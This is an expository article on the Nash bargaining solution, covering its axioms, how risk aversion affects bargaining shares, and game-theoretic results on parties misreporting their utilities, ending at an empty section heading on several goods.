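# Misrepresenting utilities and risk attitudes in Nash bargaining

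## The Nash bargaining solution and the information it needs

The Nash bargaining solution, proposed by John Nash in 1950, is a rule from game theory for deciding how two parties share the gains from an agreement. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Each party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility if the talks fail. Some economists use the rule to predict how negotiations will end, and others use it to advise an arbitrator on a reasonable compromise.

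The Nash bargaining solution takes the parties' utility functions as its input, but nobody can observe these directly. A party that would gain from a different input can misstate its preferences, appoint a delegate with different preferences, or change its own preferences before bargaining begins. Economists have worked out when these strategies help the party using them and what happens when every party uses them.

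### The bargaining problem and the Nash product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented a negotiation by a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities the two parties could get from an agreement or a lottery over agreements. The disagreement point is the pair they get if they reach no agreement. In an example from *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over the tariff the country will charge on the Union's exports. If they fail to agree, the old tariff stays and the country stays out. Either side can bring about this outcome alone by refusing to agree.

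The feasible set includes lotteries, such as a coin toss for a couple choosing between the park and the cinema, because they make the set convex (it contains every point on the line between any two of its points). Convexity ensures that the product peaks at only one point. The model uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point, so two negotiations that share both get the same solution in utilities, even if they are physically very different. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this.

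Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the parties' utilities under an agreement and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for their utilities at disagreement. The Nash solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

among those that leave neither party worse off than disagreement would.

Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showed that only maximizing this product meets them all. These are now usually stated as four conditions.

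- Pareto optimality: no feasible alternative would make one party better off without hurting the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of either party's utility function leaves the physical agreement as it was.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stands.

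Contraction independence, which later writers often call independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the contested axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected it in 1975 and proposed a rival rule that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

The proof sets the zeros and units of utility so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because the line from such a point to (1, 1) would pass through feasible points with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose edge is the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set, and contraction independence makes it the solution for the original set too.

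### Utility as a record of choices among lotteries

The utilities in the product are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced a few years earlier. They represent a person's choices among lotteries, with the preferred lottery always having the higher expected utility. Nash's example was a Mr Smith who may get a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between them. Suppose Smith likes the Cadillac best and getting no car least, so that we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. If he is indifferent between a certain Buick and a lottery with a 70% chance of the Cadillac and a 30% chance of no car, the Buick has utility 0.7.

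The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, because any function $ku + c$ with $k$ positive describes the same choices as $u$. The shape of the function does matter, because it reflects the person's attitude to risk. Suppose someone's utility from a share $x$ of a cake is $\sqrt{x}$. Half the cake for certain has utility 0.71, while a coin toss between the whole cake and nothing has utility 0.5, the same as a quarter of the cake for certain. This person would trade the coin toss for any share above a quarter, whereas someone with utility $x$ would want at least half. A concave function like the square root belongs to a risk-averse person, and a straight line to a risk-neutral one.

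These two people both want more cake, so they rank guaranteed shares identically. This ranking, known as their ordinal preferences, contains no information about risk. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* points out that under a rule that used only this ranking, the two could get different shares only because they would fare differently if they failed to agree. The Nash solution also uses the curvature of their utility functions, and a bargainer generally does worse as its own utility function becomes more concave.

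It seems odd that the Nash solution depends on the parties' attitudes to risk, because they usually agree on a division with no lottery in it. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) trace this oddity to expected utility theory, where one curve describes both how a person feels about risk and how much the person values extra wealth, so someone who reports a different curve changes both.

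### Why exaggeration does nothing and curvature does a lot

If a party multiplies its utility function by a thousand, in effect claiming to care a thousand times as much about everything, its gain over disagreement rises a thousandfold at every agreement. The product of the parties' gains rises by the same factor, so the same agreement still maximizes it, and the party does not benefit from the exaggeration.

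Under other rules, unlike Nash's, a party can gain by rescaling its utility. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, let the tariff $t$ run from 0 to 1, with utility $t$ for the candidate country and $1 - t$ for the Union. The Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2, and it stays there if the Union doubles its reported utility to $2(1 - t)$. A rule that maximised the sum of utilities would then set the tariff at 0 and give the Union everything, so the Union would gain by exaggerating. A rule that equalised the parties' gains would raise the tariff to 2/3, so the Union would do better to understate its utility.

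Scale invariance also applies when a player's stakes really change, not just when their utility is relabelled. Volij and Winter imagine two people dividing 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to either of them, with utility linear in money. If the chips are instead worth two cents each to one player, that player's stakes double, but the Nash solution divides the chips as before. So a party that claims its stakes are twice as large gets no larger share, whether or not the claim is true.

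What does matter shows up in the condition for a maximum. If the parties divide one unit, with $x$ for the first and $1 - x$ for the second, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are their utility gains over disagreement, then at the Nash solution

$$U_1'(x)/U_1(x) = U_2'(1-x)/U_2(1-x).$$

The Nash solution equates two fractions, each of which is a party's marginal utility divided by its total gain in utility. Changing the curvature of a party's utility function can alter its fraction, but changing the unit can't, because the unit cancels out. The Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that equating the fractions compares utility between persons, although textbooks commonly present the Nash solution as free of such comparisons. That seems right as far as it goes, but the dispute is about fairness, whereas a party planning to misreport is concerned with altering its fraction.

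A party can change the Nash solution by misreporting either the curvature of its utility function or how good agreements are for it relative to disagreement. To illustrate the second, suppose both parties are risk-neutral and the first claims that disagreement would be as good for it as a share $d$ of the unit. If $x$ is the first party's share, the Nash product becomes $(x - d)(1 - x)$, which peaks at $x = (1 + d)/2$. Claiming $d = 0.2$, if believed, raises the first party's share from 0.5 to 0.6.

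### Dividing one unit with power utilities

One example carries most of the later argument. Two parties divide one unit of a good, and both get zero if they disagree. The first has utility $x^a$ from its share $x$, the second $(1 - x)^b$ from the rest, with both exponents above 0 and at most 1. The lower the exponent, the more risk-averse the party. The Nash solution maximises $x^a(1-x)^b$. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives $a/x = b/(1-x)$, and so

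$$x = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

When $a = b$, the parties split equally, whatever the exponent's value. When $a = 1$ and $b = 1/2$, the risk-neutral party gets 2/3 and the risk-averse party gets 1/3. The product of their utilities is then 2/3 times 0.577, or about 0.385, compared with 0.354 at an equal split.

Both the rule and the example extend to several parties. The rule then maximises the product of all their gains, and it can raise each gain to a power $p_i$, with these weights adding up to 1. Kıbrıs interprets the weights as bargaining power. In the power example, party $i$ gets a share proportional to $p_i a_i$, its weight times its exponent. An outsider who saw only a 2/3 to 1/3 split could not tell whether the party with the larger share had twice the bargaining power or the other party was more averse to risk. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989)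 shows that unequal weights can come from differences in patience. When parties trade offers and lose from delay, the more patient party has the larger weight.

### Reporting utilities as a game

Nash assumed that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Without that assumption, someone has to report the utilities before the bargaining rule can be applied. Economists study this problem with a distortion game, which Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, sets out for any number of parties. Each party declares a utility function from a set of credible ones. The declarations determine the feasible set and the disagreement point, from which the rule selects a solution, with some device for breaking ties. The parties then carry out the agreement, and their true utilities determine how much each benefits. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion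 of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had earlier analysed such a game in which two people divide several commodities and each may declare any increasing, concave utility function.

Kıbrıs's 2008 survey includes a small version, adapted here to the division of one unit. Each party can declare either a linear or a square-root utility. The first party's share is then as follows.

| | Second declares linear | Second declares square root |
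|---|---|---|
| First declares linear | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| First declares square root | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose the first party really is risk-neutral and the second really has the square-root utility. If both are honest, the second gets 1/3. If the second claims to be risk-neutral, it gets 1/2, and its true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71. The same lie would also help if the first party had declared a square root, raising the second's share from 1/2 to 2/3. Declaring linear utility is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other party does. A rule is strategy-proof if an honest report is a best choice whatever the others report, so the Nash solution is not strategy-proof even when the parties can declare only these two functions. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, established the general result for parties who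 may declare any concave function.

When parties bargain over a single good, everyone knows that each wants more of it, so a party can lie only about its attitude to risk. With several goods, a party can also misstate which of them it likes, and the analysis gets harder.

This table involves both the Nash solution and Nash equilibrium. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' utility gains for a given pair of utility functions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone, and in a distortion game the strategies are reports. The Nash solution for the true utilities is a split of 2/3 to 1/3. In the Nash equilibrium, both parties report linear utility, so they receive the Nash solution for those reports, which is an equal split.

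Nash also derived his solution from a model of the negotiation itself in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In later models, the parties exchange offers under a small risk that any refusal ends the talks. Binmore and colleagues show that the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks towards zero. The parties in these models choose only their offers and already know each other's preferences. The results therefore support the Nash solution as a prediction when utilities are known, but leave open whether anyone would reveal those utilities truthfully.

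### Reports, delegates and changed values

A bargainer can put a different utility function into the Nash product without lying. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) distinguished the options before anyone had formalized a distortion game. In one example, a buyer wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than 16,000 dollars for a house worth 20,000 to him. He can lie about his circumstances, but lies are hard to prove. He can also, in Schelling's phrase, "make it true", for example by betting a third party 5,000 dollars that he will not pay more than 16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who has seen the bet can take the 16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also describes using an agent who has different incentives. A car insurer can threaten to go to court more credibly than its client can, because it has a reputation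 to maintain for future accidents.

In the division of one unit, the party with square-root utility can raise its share from 1/3 to 1/2 in three ways. It can report linear utility, send a delegate who is risk-neutral over the share and whose utility replaces its own in the product, or become risk-neutral itself before the talks start. Each changes its exponent from 1/2 to 1. The other side must believe a false report, however, and must see that a delegate's terms are binding, while a change of values must be both real and visible.

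Comparing outcomes requires a fixed utility function, and the natural choice is the one the party had at the outset. A party that makes a false report never had any other, and a principal who sends a delegate still cares about its own utility, not the delegate's. The choice matters when a party changes its values. Suppose that Schelling's buyer wants the house because it is near his business. If he moves the business away, the house is worth only 16,000 dollars to him, and Schelling observes that he is no better off for getting it at that price. Suppose instead that he leaves the business where it is and trains himself not to mind a long commute, so that he now values the house at 16,000 dollars. If he buys it at that price, he gains nothing by his new values but 4,000 dollars by his original ones.

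## How risk aversion changes what a bargainer gets

When two parties with power utilities divide one unit, the party with the lower exponent gets the smaller share. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this pattern is general. If two parties bargain over agreements that involve no risk, and one is replaced by someone who ranks the sure outcomes in the same order but has a more concave utility function, the other party does better under the Nash solution. Volij and Winter count this among the most quoted results in bargaining theory.

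The theorem assumes that the replacement bargainer is more averse to every gamble than the original, that the agreements themselves carry no risk, and that both parties maximise expected utility. Economists have since relaxed each assumption and each time found cases where risk aversion doesn't hurt a bargainer or even helps.

### A proof for a single good

Suppose two parties divide one unit, with $x$ going to party 1 and $s = 1 - x$ to party 2. Party 2's new utility function $V$ is more concave than its old one, $U_2$, if $V = k(U_2)$, where $k$ is increasing and strictly concave. Equivalently, party 2 would accept a smaller sure share in exchange for any given lottery over shares under $V$ than under $U_2$. All utilities are zero at disagreement, so $k(0) = 0$.

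At the Nash solution, each party's marginal utility divided by its utility gain comes to the same number. The new party 2's fraction is

$$\frac{V'(s)}{V(s)} = \frac{k'(U_2(s))\,U_2'(s)}{k(U_2(s))}.$$

Because $k$ is concave and starts at zero, its slope at any point is smaller than the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point, so $k'(u) < k(u)/u$. It follows that

$$\frac{V'(s)}{V(s)} < \frac{U_2'(s)}{U_2(s)}.$$

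At the old agreement, party 2's fraction is now below party 1's. The logarithm of the Nash product changes with $x$ at a rate equal to party 1's fraction minus party 2's. This rate was zero at the old agreement and is now positive, so the product grows if party 1 gets more. With concave utilities, the logarithm has a single peak, which must now be at a larger share for party 1.

Two risk-neutral parties, for example, split the unit equally, and each party's ratio of marginal utility to utility is then 1/0.5, or 2. If party 2 instead has the square-root utility, its ratio at the equal split falls to 1, while party 1's is still 2. The ratios are equal again, at 1.5, when party 1 has 2/3 and party 2 has 1/3, which is the new Nash solution.

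### Fear of ruin

Turned upside down, the fraction becomes utility gain divided by marginal utility. Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced this quantity in 1977 and named it fear of ruin. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, explain it through insurance. Imagine someone with wealth $w$ who has a small probability $p$ of losing all of it, and set the utility of having nothing to zero. The most this person would pay to remove the danger is the premium $z$ that solves $u(w - z) = (1 - p)u(w)$. For small $p$ this gives approximately

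$$z \approx p\,\frac{u(w)}{u'(w)}.$$

Fear of ruin is therefore the amount a person would pay, per unit of probability, to avoid a small chance of losing everything. It equals $w$ for a risk-neutral person and is higher for a risk-averse one.

In bargaining, ruin means that the talks break down and a party loses its whole gain from the agreement. The Nash solution equates the two parties' fear of ruin. With utility $x^a$, fear of ruin is $x/a$, so at the split of 2/3 to 1/3 it is 2/3 for both the risk-neutral party and the party with square-root utility. Either would give up about 0.0067 of the unit to remove a 1% chance that the deal collapses, although the second party's share is half as large. Foncel and Treich describe each stage of a negotiation as a gamble in which a party risks everything it has won so far for a small addition. A party with more fear of ruin is less willing to take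 that gamble.

A more concave utility function always brings more fear of ruin, but the converse fails. Foncel and Treich show that one person has more fear of ruin than another at every level of wealth exactly when the first person's utility is $T(u)$, where $u$ is the second person's utility, $T(0) = 0$, and $T(u)/u$ falls as $u$ rises. Their example is $T(x) = (x - 2)^3 + 8$ for amounts between 0 and 2.8. Someone with this utility for money would accept a fair bet between 2.2 and 2.8, because the function is convex in that range, yet has more fear of ruin than a risk-neutral person at every amount. Since the proof above used only the fact that $k(u)/u$ falls, it is fear of ruin that reduces a party's share, and a general dislike of gambling reduces it only because it brings fear of ruin.

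### More parties and other bargaining rules

Lars Tyge Nielsen extended the analysis to more than two parties in 1984. When the parties divide a single good, their fractions are equal at the Nash solution, and each party's fraction falls as its share grows. If one party becomes more risk-averse, its fraction at any given share is lower than before. If the common value stayed the same or rose, that party's share would shrink and no other party's would grow, so part of the good would be left over. The common value must therefore fall, which means every other party's share rises. For example, three risk-neutral parties get 1/3 each, but if one of them instead has the square-root utility, it gets 1/5 and the other two get 2/5 each. In *Risk Sensitivity in Bargaining and A Monotone Solution to Nashs bargaining Problem*, Lahiri (1988) found that all the opponents also gain under a different rule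 that he proposed.

Kihlstrom and his co-authors also proved their theorem for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gains. If each party's utility is scaled to run from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole unit, the rule picks the division at which the two utilities are equal. A more concave function with the same endpoints is higher everywhere between them, so the more risk-averse party reaches the common level with a smaller share. Against a risk-neutral opponent, a party with square-root utility gets about 0.38 of the unit under this rule, compared with 0.33 under Nash's.

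In *Risk sensitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity of bargaining solutions*, De Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983) kept Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality, scale invariance and contraction independence, but replaced symmetry with the weaker condition that no party should end up worse off than at disagreement. They proved that under every rule satisfying these conditions, a party never loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. These rules are the Nash solutions with unequal weights and two extreme rules that give one party the most it can get. Contraction independence can't simply be dropped, because they also constructed a continuous rule that satisfies the other conditions but under which a party can lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

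Kihlstrom and his co-authors showed that if a party always benefits from its opponent's risk aversion under a Pareto-optimal rule, the rule must be scale-invariant. Changing the unit of one party's utility function is a straight-line transformation, which counts as weakly concave, and so is changing it back. The other party can't lose from either change, so it can't gain from either. Under such a rule, exaggerating by scaling up all of one's utilities therefore has no effect. Peters (1992), in *Risk properties*, finds it surprising how widely the intuition that a player's risk aversion benefits the others holds across bargaining rules.

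### The gambles that matter

The theorem applies only when one bargainer is more averse than the other to every possible gamble. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that its conclusion can reverse when there are exceptions. For any given bargainer, there is another who is more averse to all gambles except those that might end in breakdown or something about as bad, yet who gets a better deal than the first against every opponent in the class the paper considers.

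The argument starts from elasticity, the percentage rise in a party's utility when its share rises by one per cent. Elasticity equals the share divided by the fear of ruin, and for the power utility $x^a$ it is $a$. One bargainer would do better than another against a given opponent if and only if the first has the higher elasticity at the agreement the second would reach.

Rausser and Simon then describe a bargainer who badly wants an agreement but cares little which one, so utility rises steeply over the first small share of the good and is almost flat afterwards. In one example from the family they use, utility is $9x$ for shares up to 0.1 and $(8 + x)/9$ for larger shares. A tenth of the unit provides 90% of the possible utility. Utility is linear above that point, so this bargainer is risk-neutral about every gamble between shares of at least a tenth. Someone with square-root utility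 is more averse to all of those gambles.

Against a risk-neutral opponent, the square-root bargainer gets 1/3. The other gets only 0.1, because beyond the bend an extra bit of share adds too little to its utility to make up for the opponent's loss. The elasticities predict this ranking, since at a share of 1/3 the square-root bargainer's is 0.5 and the other's is 0.04. The order of the two bargainers' risk aversion reverses on gambles that include getting nothing. In place of a coin toss between the whole unit and nothing, the square-root bargainer would accept any sure share above 0.25, and the other would accept any above 0.056.

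Rausser and Simon also prove a positive result about which risk attitudes matter. Suppose a bargainer would agree to a certain share with a given opponent. Anyone more averse than this bargainer to gambles among shares no larger than that one will do worse against the same opponent, regardless of how that person or the original bargainer views gambles among larger shares.

Another of their diagrams shows that the comparison depends on the shape of the utility curves near the agreed split. The first bargainer gets at least as much utility as the second from every share, and nearly the same utility from half the good. The second bargainer's curve bends just before the halfway point, and the first's bends just after it. Against an opponent identical to the second bargainer, the second would get half. The first would get more than half, because the first's utility is still rising steeply at that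 point.

Rausser and Simon allow two readings of their result. Either the literature has put too much weight on the theorem, or gambles that can end in breakdown differ in kind from gambles among agreements. The second reading seems better, because the Nash solution compares only the bargainers' fear of ruin, which is their attitude to risking their whole gain. "Almost all gambles" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, since the exceptions are the gambles a negotiator takes by holding out. Rausser and Simon's construction still matters for predicting bargaining from measured attitudes to risk, because tests whose lotteries always pay more than disagreement could rank two negotiators in the wrong order.

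### When the agreement carries a risk

So far, parties have known what they will get from an agreement. Under many contracts they don't, and Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can then help a bargainer. Intuitively, if an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement, the other side must offer better terms to a more risk-averse party to get it to sign.

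Suppose party 2 can do a job that is worth 1 to party 1, but doing it exposes party 2 to a loss of 1 with probability 1/2. Party 1 pays a fixed fee $t$ and so gains $1 - t$. If party 2 is risk-neutral, its expected gain is $t - 0.5$. The Nash product $(1 - t)(t - 0.5)$ is largest at $t = 0.75$, where each side gains 0.25.

Now give party 2 the risk-averse utility $1 - e^{-z}$, where $z$ is its money gain. It ends up with $t$ half the time and $t - 1$ the other half, so its expected utility is

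$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t} - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-(t-1)} \approx 1 - 1.859\,e^{-t}.$$

This is zero at a fee of 0.62, the least party 2 would now accept. Multiplying by $1 - t$ and maximising gives a fee of about 0.80. Party 2's risk aversion raises its fee and cuts party 1's gain from 0.25 to 0.20. A risk-neutral party 2 would therefore benefit from pretending to be risk-averse, since the higher fee would raise its true expected gain from 0.25 to 0.30.

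Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, separate two opposing effects of risk aversion here. They measure everything in certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a party considers as good as its risky prospects. The first effect is a smaller surplus, because party 2's minimum fee rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and leaves 0.38 to share instead of 0.50. The second is the familiar loss of bargaining power for the risk-averse party. An equal division of the surplus would put the fee at 0.81, but the Nash solution puts it slightly lower, so party 2 gets 0.18 of the 0.38 and party 1 gets 0.20. Party 2 gets a higher fee only because the rise in its minimum outweighs its weaker bargaining position.

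The example depends on the fee being fixed. If party 1 is risk-neutral, both sides would do better with a contract under which party 1 reimburses any loss and pays a smaller fee. Party 2's gain would then be certain, and risk aversion would reduce it, as it usually does. Party 2 would gain 0.25 if risk-neutral but about 0.235 if risk-averse, while party 1's expected gain would rise from 0.25 to 0.265. Risk aversion helps party 2 in the example because the fixed fee leaves the risk with the party that minds it more. Moral hazard might justify a fixed fee, since a contractor with full reimbursement has little reason to be careful.

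The outcome without an agreement can also be risky. Li and colleagues cite Safra, Zhou and Zilcha (1990), who analysed such bargaining, for the finding that the standard result can fail when both agreement and disagreement are risky. In Li and colleagues' own model, the standard result holds if only disagreement is risky. Insurance is an example. Suppose party 2 already has the liability from the earlier example and bargains with a risk-neutral insurer over the premium for taking it on. If party 2 were risk-neutral, it would pay at most the expected loss of 0.50, which would leave no gain to share. With utility $1 - e^{-z}$, it would pay up to 0.62. The Nash premium is then about 0.56, which gives the insurer an expected profit of about 0.06, all of it due to party 2's risk aversion.

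Li and colleagues explain these cases by comparing the variance party 2 faces with and without an agreement. They assume that both parties have exponential utilities, that the risks are normally distributed, and that the parties share any risk in the agreement efficiently. If party 2 faces more variance without an agreement, any increase in its risk aversion benefits party 1. If it faces more variance with the agreement, party 1 can gain or lose, and it loses once the agreement is risky enough. They apply the same reasoning to a firm that bargains with a risk-averse manager over incentive pay. A firm that could dictate the contract would always prefer a less risk-averse manager, because incentive pay exposes the manager to risk and the firm has to compensate the manager for it, but a firm that must bargain can prefer a more risk-averse manager, provided that production is not very risky.

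### Bargainers who do not maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory ties a person's attitude to risk to the value that person places on extra money. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, published in 1987, separates the two. An expected-utility maximiser transforms amounts of money into utilities and takes the probabilities as they are. In the dual theory, a person takes the amounts as they are and transforms the probabilities. The value of a lottery that pays a random share $r$ is

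$$\int_0^1 g(\Pr[r > t])\,dt,$$

where $g$ rises from 0 to 1. A sure share $x$ is then worth exactly $x$, and a chance $p$ of the whole unit is worth $g(p)$. The person is risk-averse if $g$ is convex and risk-loving if it is concave.

A dual-theory party with $g(p) = p^2$ is indifferent between a coin toss for the whole unit and a quarter of the unit for certain, and so is the party with square-root utility. Against a risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution gives the square-root party 1/3 of the unit. It gives the dual-theory party 1/2, because the Nash product is then $x(1 - x)$. Volij and Winter prove that any two risk-averse parties in the dual theory each get half, regardless of how risk-averse either one is.

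With risk-lovers, the effect is reversed. Two risk-loving parties would rather gamble for the whole unit than divide it, so they bargain over each party's chance of winning. If party 1 wins with probability $p$, the Nash solution maximises $f(p)\,g(1 - p)$, where $f$ and $g$ are the parties' own probability functions. This is the same calculation as for dividing a good, with probabilities in place of shares. If party 1 takes probabilities at face value and party 2 has the risk-loving function $g(p) = \sqrt{p}$, party 2 gets the unit with probability 1/3. Becoming fonder of risk therefore lowers a party's chance of winning and raises its opponent's. Two risk-loving expected-utility maximisers would instead toss a fair coin for the whole unit, however much they like to gamble.

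In Volij and Winter's setting, risk attitudes affect the agreement under expected utility theory when its outcome is certain, and under the dual theory when it is a lottery. Volij and Winter leave it to experiments to determine whether the dual theory describes bargainers better. They also mention 1993 work by Safra and Zilcha, who allowed a much wider range of preferences and found that more risk aversion could shift the outcome in either direction.

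### Why risk matters when the outcome is certain

Roth used "strategic risk" to explain why risk attitudes affect the outcome even when the division itself involves no risk. During the talks, neither party knows what the other will do, so each sees some chance of ending without a deal. In *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, Roth (1978) had treated taking part in a negotiation as a prospect that a person can value much like a lottery ticket. The value depends on the person's attitude to strategic risk, and the Nash solution gives the value for someone who is neutral towards that risk.

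Volij and Winter object that these probabilities do not appear in Nash's model, and they doubt that an unmodelled chance of failure could explain the result. The objection seems fair as a criticism of the axioms, but it is weaker against models that include the risk of failure.

Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992) include the risk of breakdown in their definition of the bargaining solution. An agreement meets their definition if, whenever one party would accept some probability of breakdown to demand something better, the other would accept the same probability to keep the agreement. For expected-utility maximisers, this agreement is the Nash solution.

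Each party's willingness to risk breakdown determines which demands succeed, even though neither has to take that risk in the end. Suppose party 1 is risk-neutral, party 2's utility is the square root of its share, and they start from an equal split. If party 1 demands 2/3, it would accept up to a 25% chance of breakdown, since a 75% chance of 2/3 is worth the same to it as 1/2 for certain. Party 2 would accept at most an 18% chance of breakdown to hold out for 1/2 rather than take 1/3, because $\sqrt{1/3}$ is about 82% of $\sqrt{1/2}$. Party 1 can therefore outlast party 2, and the equal split fails. Now suppose they start from the Nash division, with 2/3 for party 1 and 1/3 for party 2, and party 1 demands 3/4. Party 1 would accept at most an 11% chance of breakdown, while party 2 would accept up to 13% to keep its third, so the demand fails.

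Volij and Winter show that the same risk aversion can lower a bargainer's share or leave it unchanged, depending on what pushes the parties to agree. In one version of the game of alternating offers, the parties lose from delay, and dual-theory bargainers reach the same division however risk-averse they are. In another version, delay is harmless, but every refusal carries a fixed chance that the talks end. A party with $g(p) = p^2$ then behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility. As the chance of breakdown shrinks towards zero, its share against a risk-neutral opponent approaches 1/3, although the Nash product for its dual-theory utility gives it 1/2.

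In *Bargaining and boldness*, Burgos, Grant and Kajii obtain a more general result for several parties who take turns making offers under a risk of breakdown. They assume that preferences are smooth, but not that the parties maximise expected utility. As the risk vanishes, the parties reach an outcome at which all are equally willing to risk disagreement for a slightly better outcome. For expected-utility maximisers, this willingness is the inverse of fear of ruin. In a model by Rasmusen, the probability of breakdown depends on how tough the parties are. The party with the larger share has more to lose and so less reason to be tough, which pushes the shares towards equality.

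However, a model that includes strategic risk need not reproduce the theorem. In Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, two parties make incompatible demands for a flow of output, and each waits for the other to concede. Nothing is produced in the meantime, and neither party knows how risk-averse the other is. More risk-averse people concede earlier. When potential opponents become more risk-averse, a person gains if both sides come from a single population, much as the theorem would suggest, but loses if they come from separate populations. With separate populations, each side's equilibrium rate of concession must keep the other side willing to wait, so a person's own side has to concede faster when its opponents are more risk-averse.

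## Claiming to be risk-neutral when only risk-averse reports are believed

If risk aversion reduces a bargainer's share, the bargainer should gain by hiding it. The earlier table shows this for two possible reports, linear and square-root. Crawford and Varian let the parties declare any concave utility function over a single good and found that reporting a linear one is still a dominant strategy. When both parties report linear utility, they split the good equally, however risk-averse either of them really is.

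### The game with one good

In this version of the distortion game, two parties divide one unit, and everyone knows that neither gets any of it if they disagree. Each declares an increasing, concave utility function that equals zero at a share of zero.

Concave reports always lead to a sure division rather than a lottery, so a party's true attitude to risk doesn't affect which outcome it prefers. It wants the largest share it can get. The two shares add up to one, so whatever one party gains by its report, the other loses.

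The proof uses elasticity, which for a declared function $v$ and a share $s$ is

$$e(s) = \frac{s\,v'(s)}{v(s)}.$$

If $v$ is concave and starts at zero, its slope at $s$ is at most $v(s)/s$, the slope of the line from the origin to $(s, v(s))$. Its elasticity is therefore at most 1. If $v$ is linear, the two slopes are equal and the elasticity is 1 at every share.

Now hold party 1's report fixed at some concave $u_1$, and suppose that party 2 declares a linear function and receives $s^*$. At the Nash solution the two fractions of marginal utility to utility are equal, so

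$$\frac{1}{s^*} = \frac{u_1'(1-s^*)}{u_1(1-s^*)}.$$

If party 2 had declared some other concave $v$, its fraction at this division would have been $e(s^*)/s^*$, which is at most $1/s^*$ and so no larger than party 1's. Moving more of the good to party 2 therefore could not raise the Nash product. Because the logarithm of the product has a single peak, the peak must lie at $s^*$ or at a smaller share for party 2, so no other report gets party 2 more than the linear one. This holds for every concave $u_1$, so party 2 does not need to know or guess what party 1 will declare.

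The same condition implies that the ratio of the two shares equals the ratio of the two elasticities at the agreement. A party that declares a linear function has the highest elasticity allowed and so gets at least half, whatever the other declares. Since both can secure half and there is only one unit, each gets exactly half in every Nash equilibrium.

A few other reports do equally well in particular cases. Against a linear opponent, for instance, a party can report a utility function that is linear up to a share of one half and flatter beyond it, and still get half. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, this report would lower the party's share, as would any other departure from a straight line.

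### Who gains from the lies

With power utilities, party 2's share comes out as follows.

| True exponents of parties 1 and 2 | Both honest | Only party 2 claims to be risk-neutral | Both claim to be risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the true exponents are 1 and 1/2, the first party is already risk-neutral, so its best report is the truth. It still loses a sixth of the unit when the second party falsely claims to be risk-neutral too.

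If both exponents are 1/2, either party would gain by lying alone, but if both lie, they get the same shares as if both had been honest. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players end up worse off. Each party still has to lie, because a party that is honest while the other lies would get only a third.

With exponents of 1/2 and 1/4, both parties lie. The second party's true utility rises from 0.76 to 0.84, while the first's falls from 0.82 to 0.71. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, makes the general point that the closer a party is to risk neutrality, the less it can distort its report, and regards the outcome as biased towards the more risk-averse party.

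Sometimes neither party is more risk-averse across all gambles. The party that gains from lying is then the one whose true utility has the lower elasticity at an equal split, because honest reports would give it less than half. For example, suppose one party's utility is $9x$ up to a tenth of the unit and $(8+x)/9$ beyond that, and its opponent has square-root utility. The first party would get only a tenth if both were honest. When both claim to be risk-neutral, it hides how little it cares about anything beyond the first tenth and gets half.

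The result also holds for larger groups. When several parties share a single good, a party that reports a linear utility function gets at least as much as anyone else, and if all $n$ parties do so, each gets $1/n$. If the rule gives the parties unequal weights, linear reports produce shares equal to the weights. For example, two parties with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 get 0.6 and 0.4 of the good. When the parties misreport in this way, their shares still reflect differences in bargaining power but no longer reflect differences in risk attitude.

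### Several goods when everyone knows the parties' tastes

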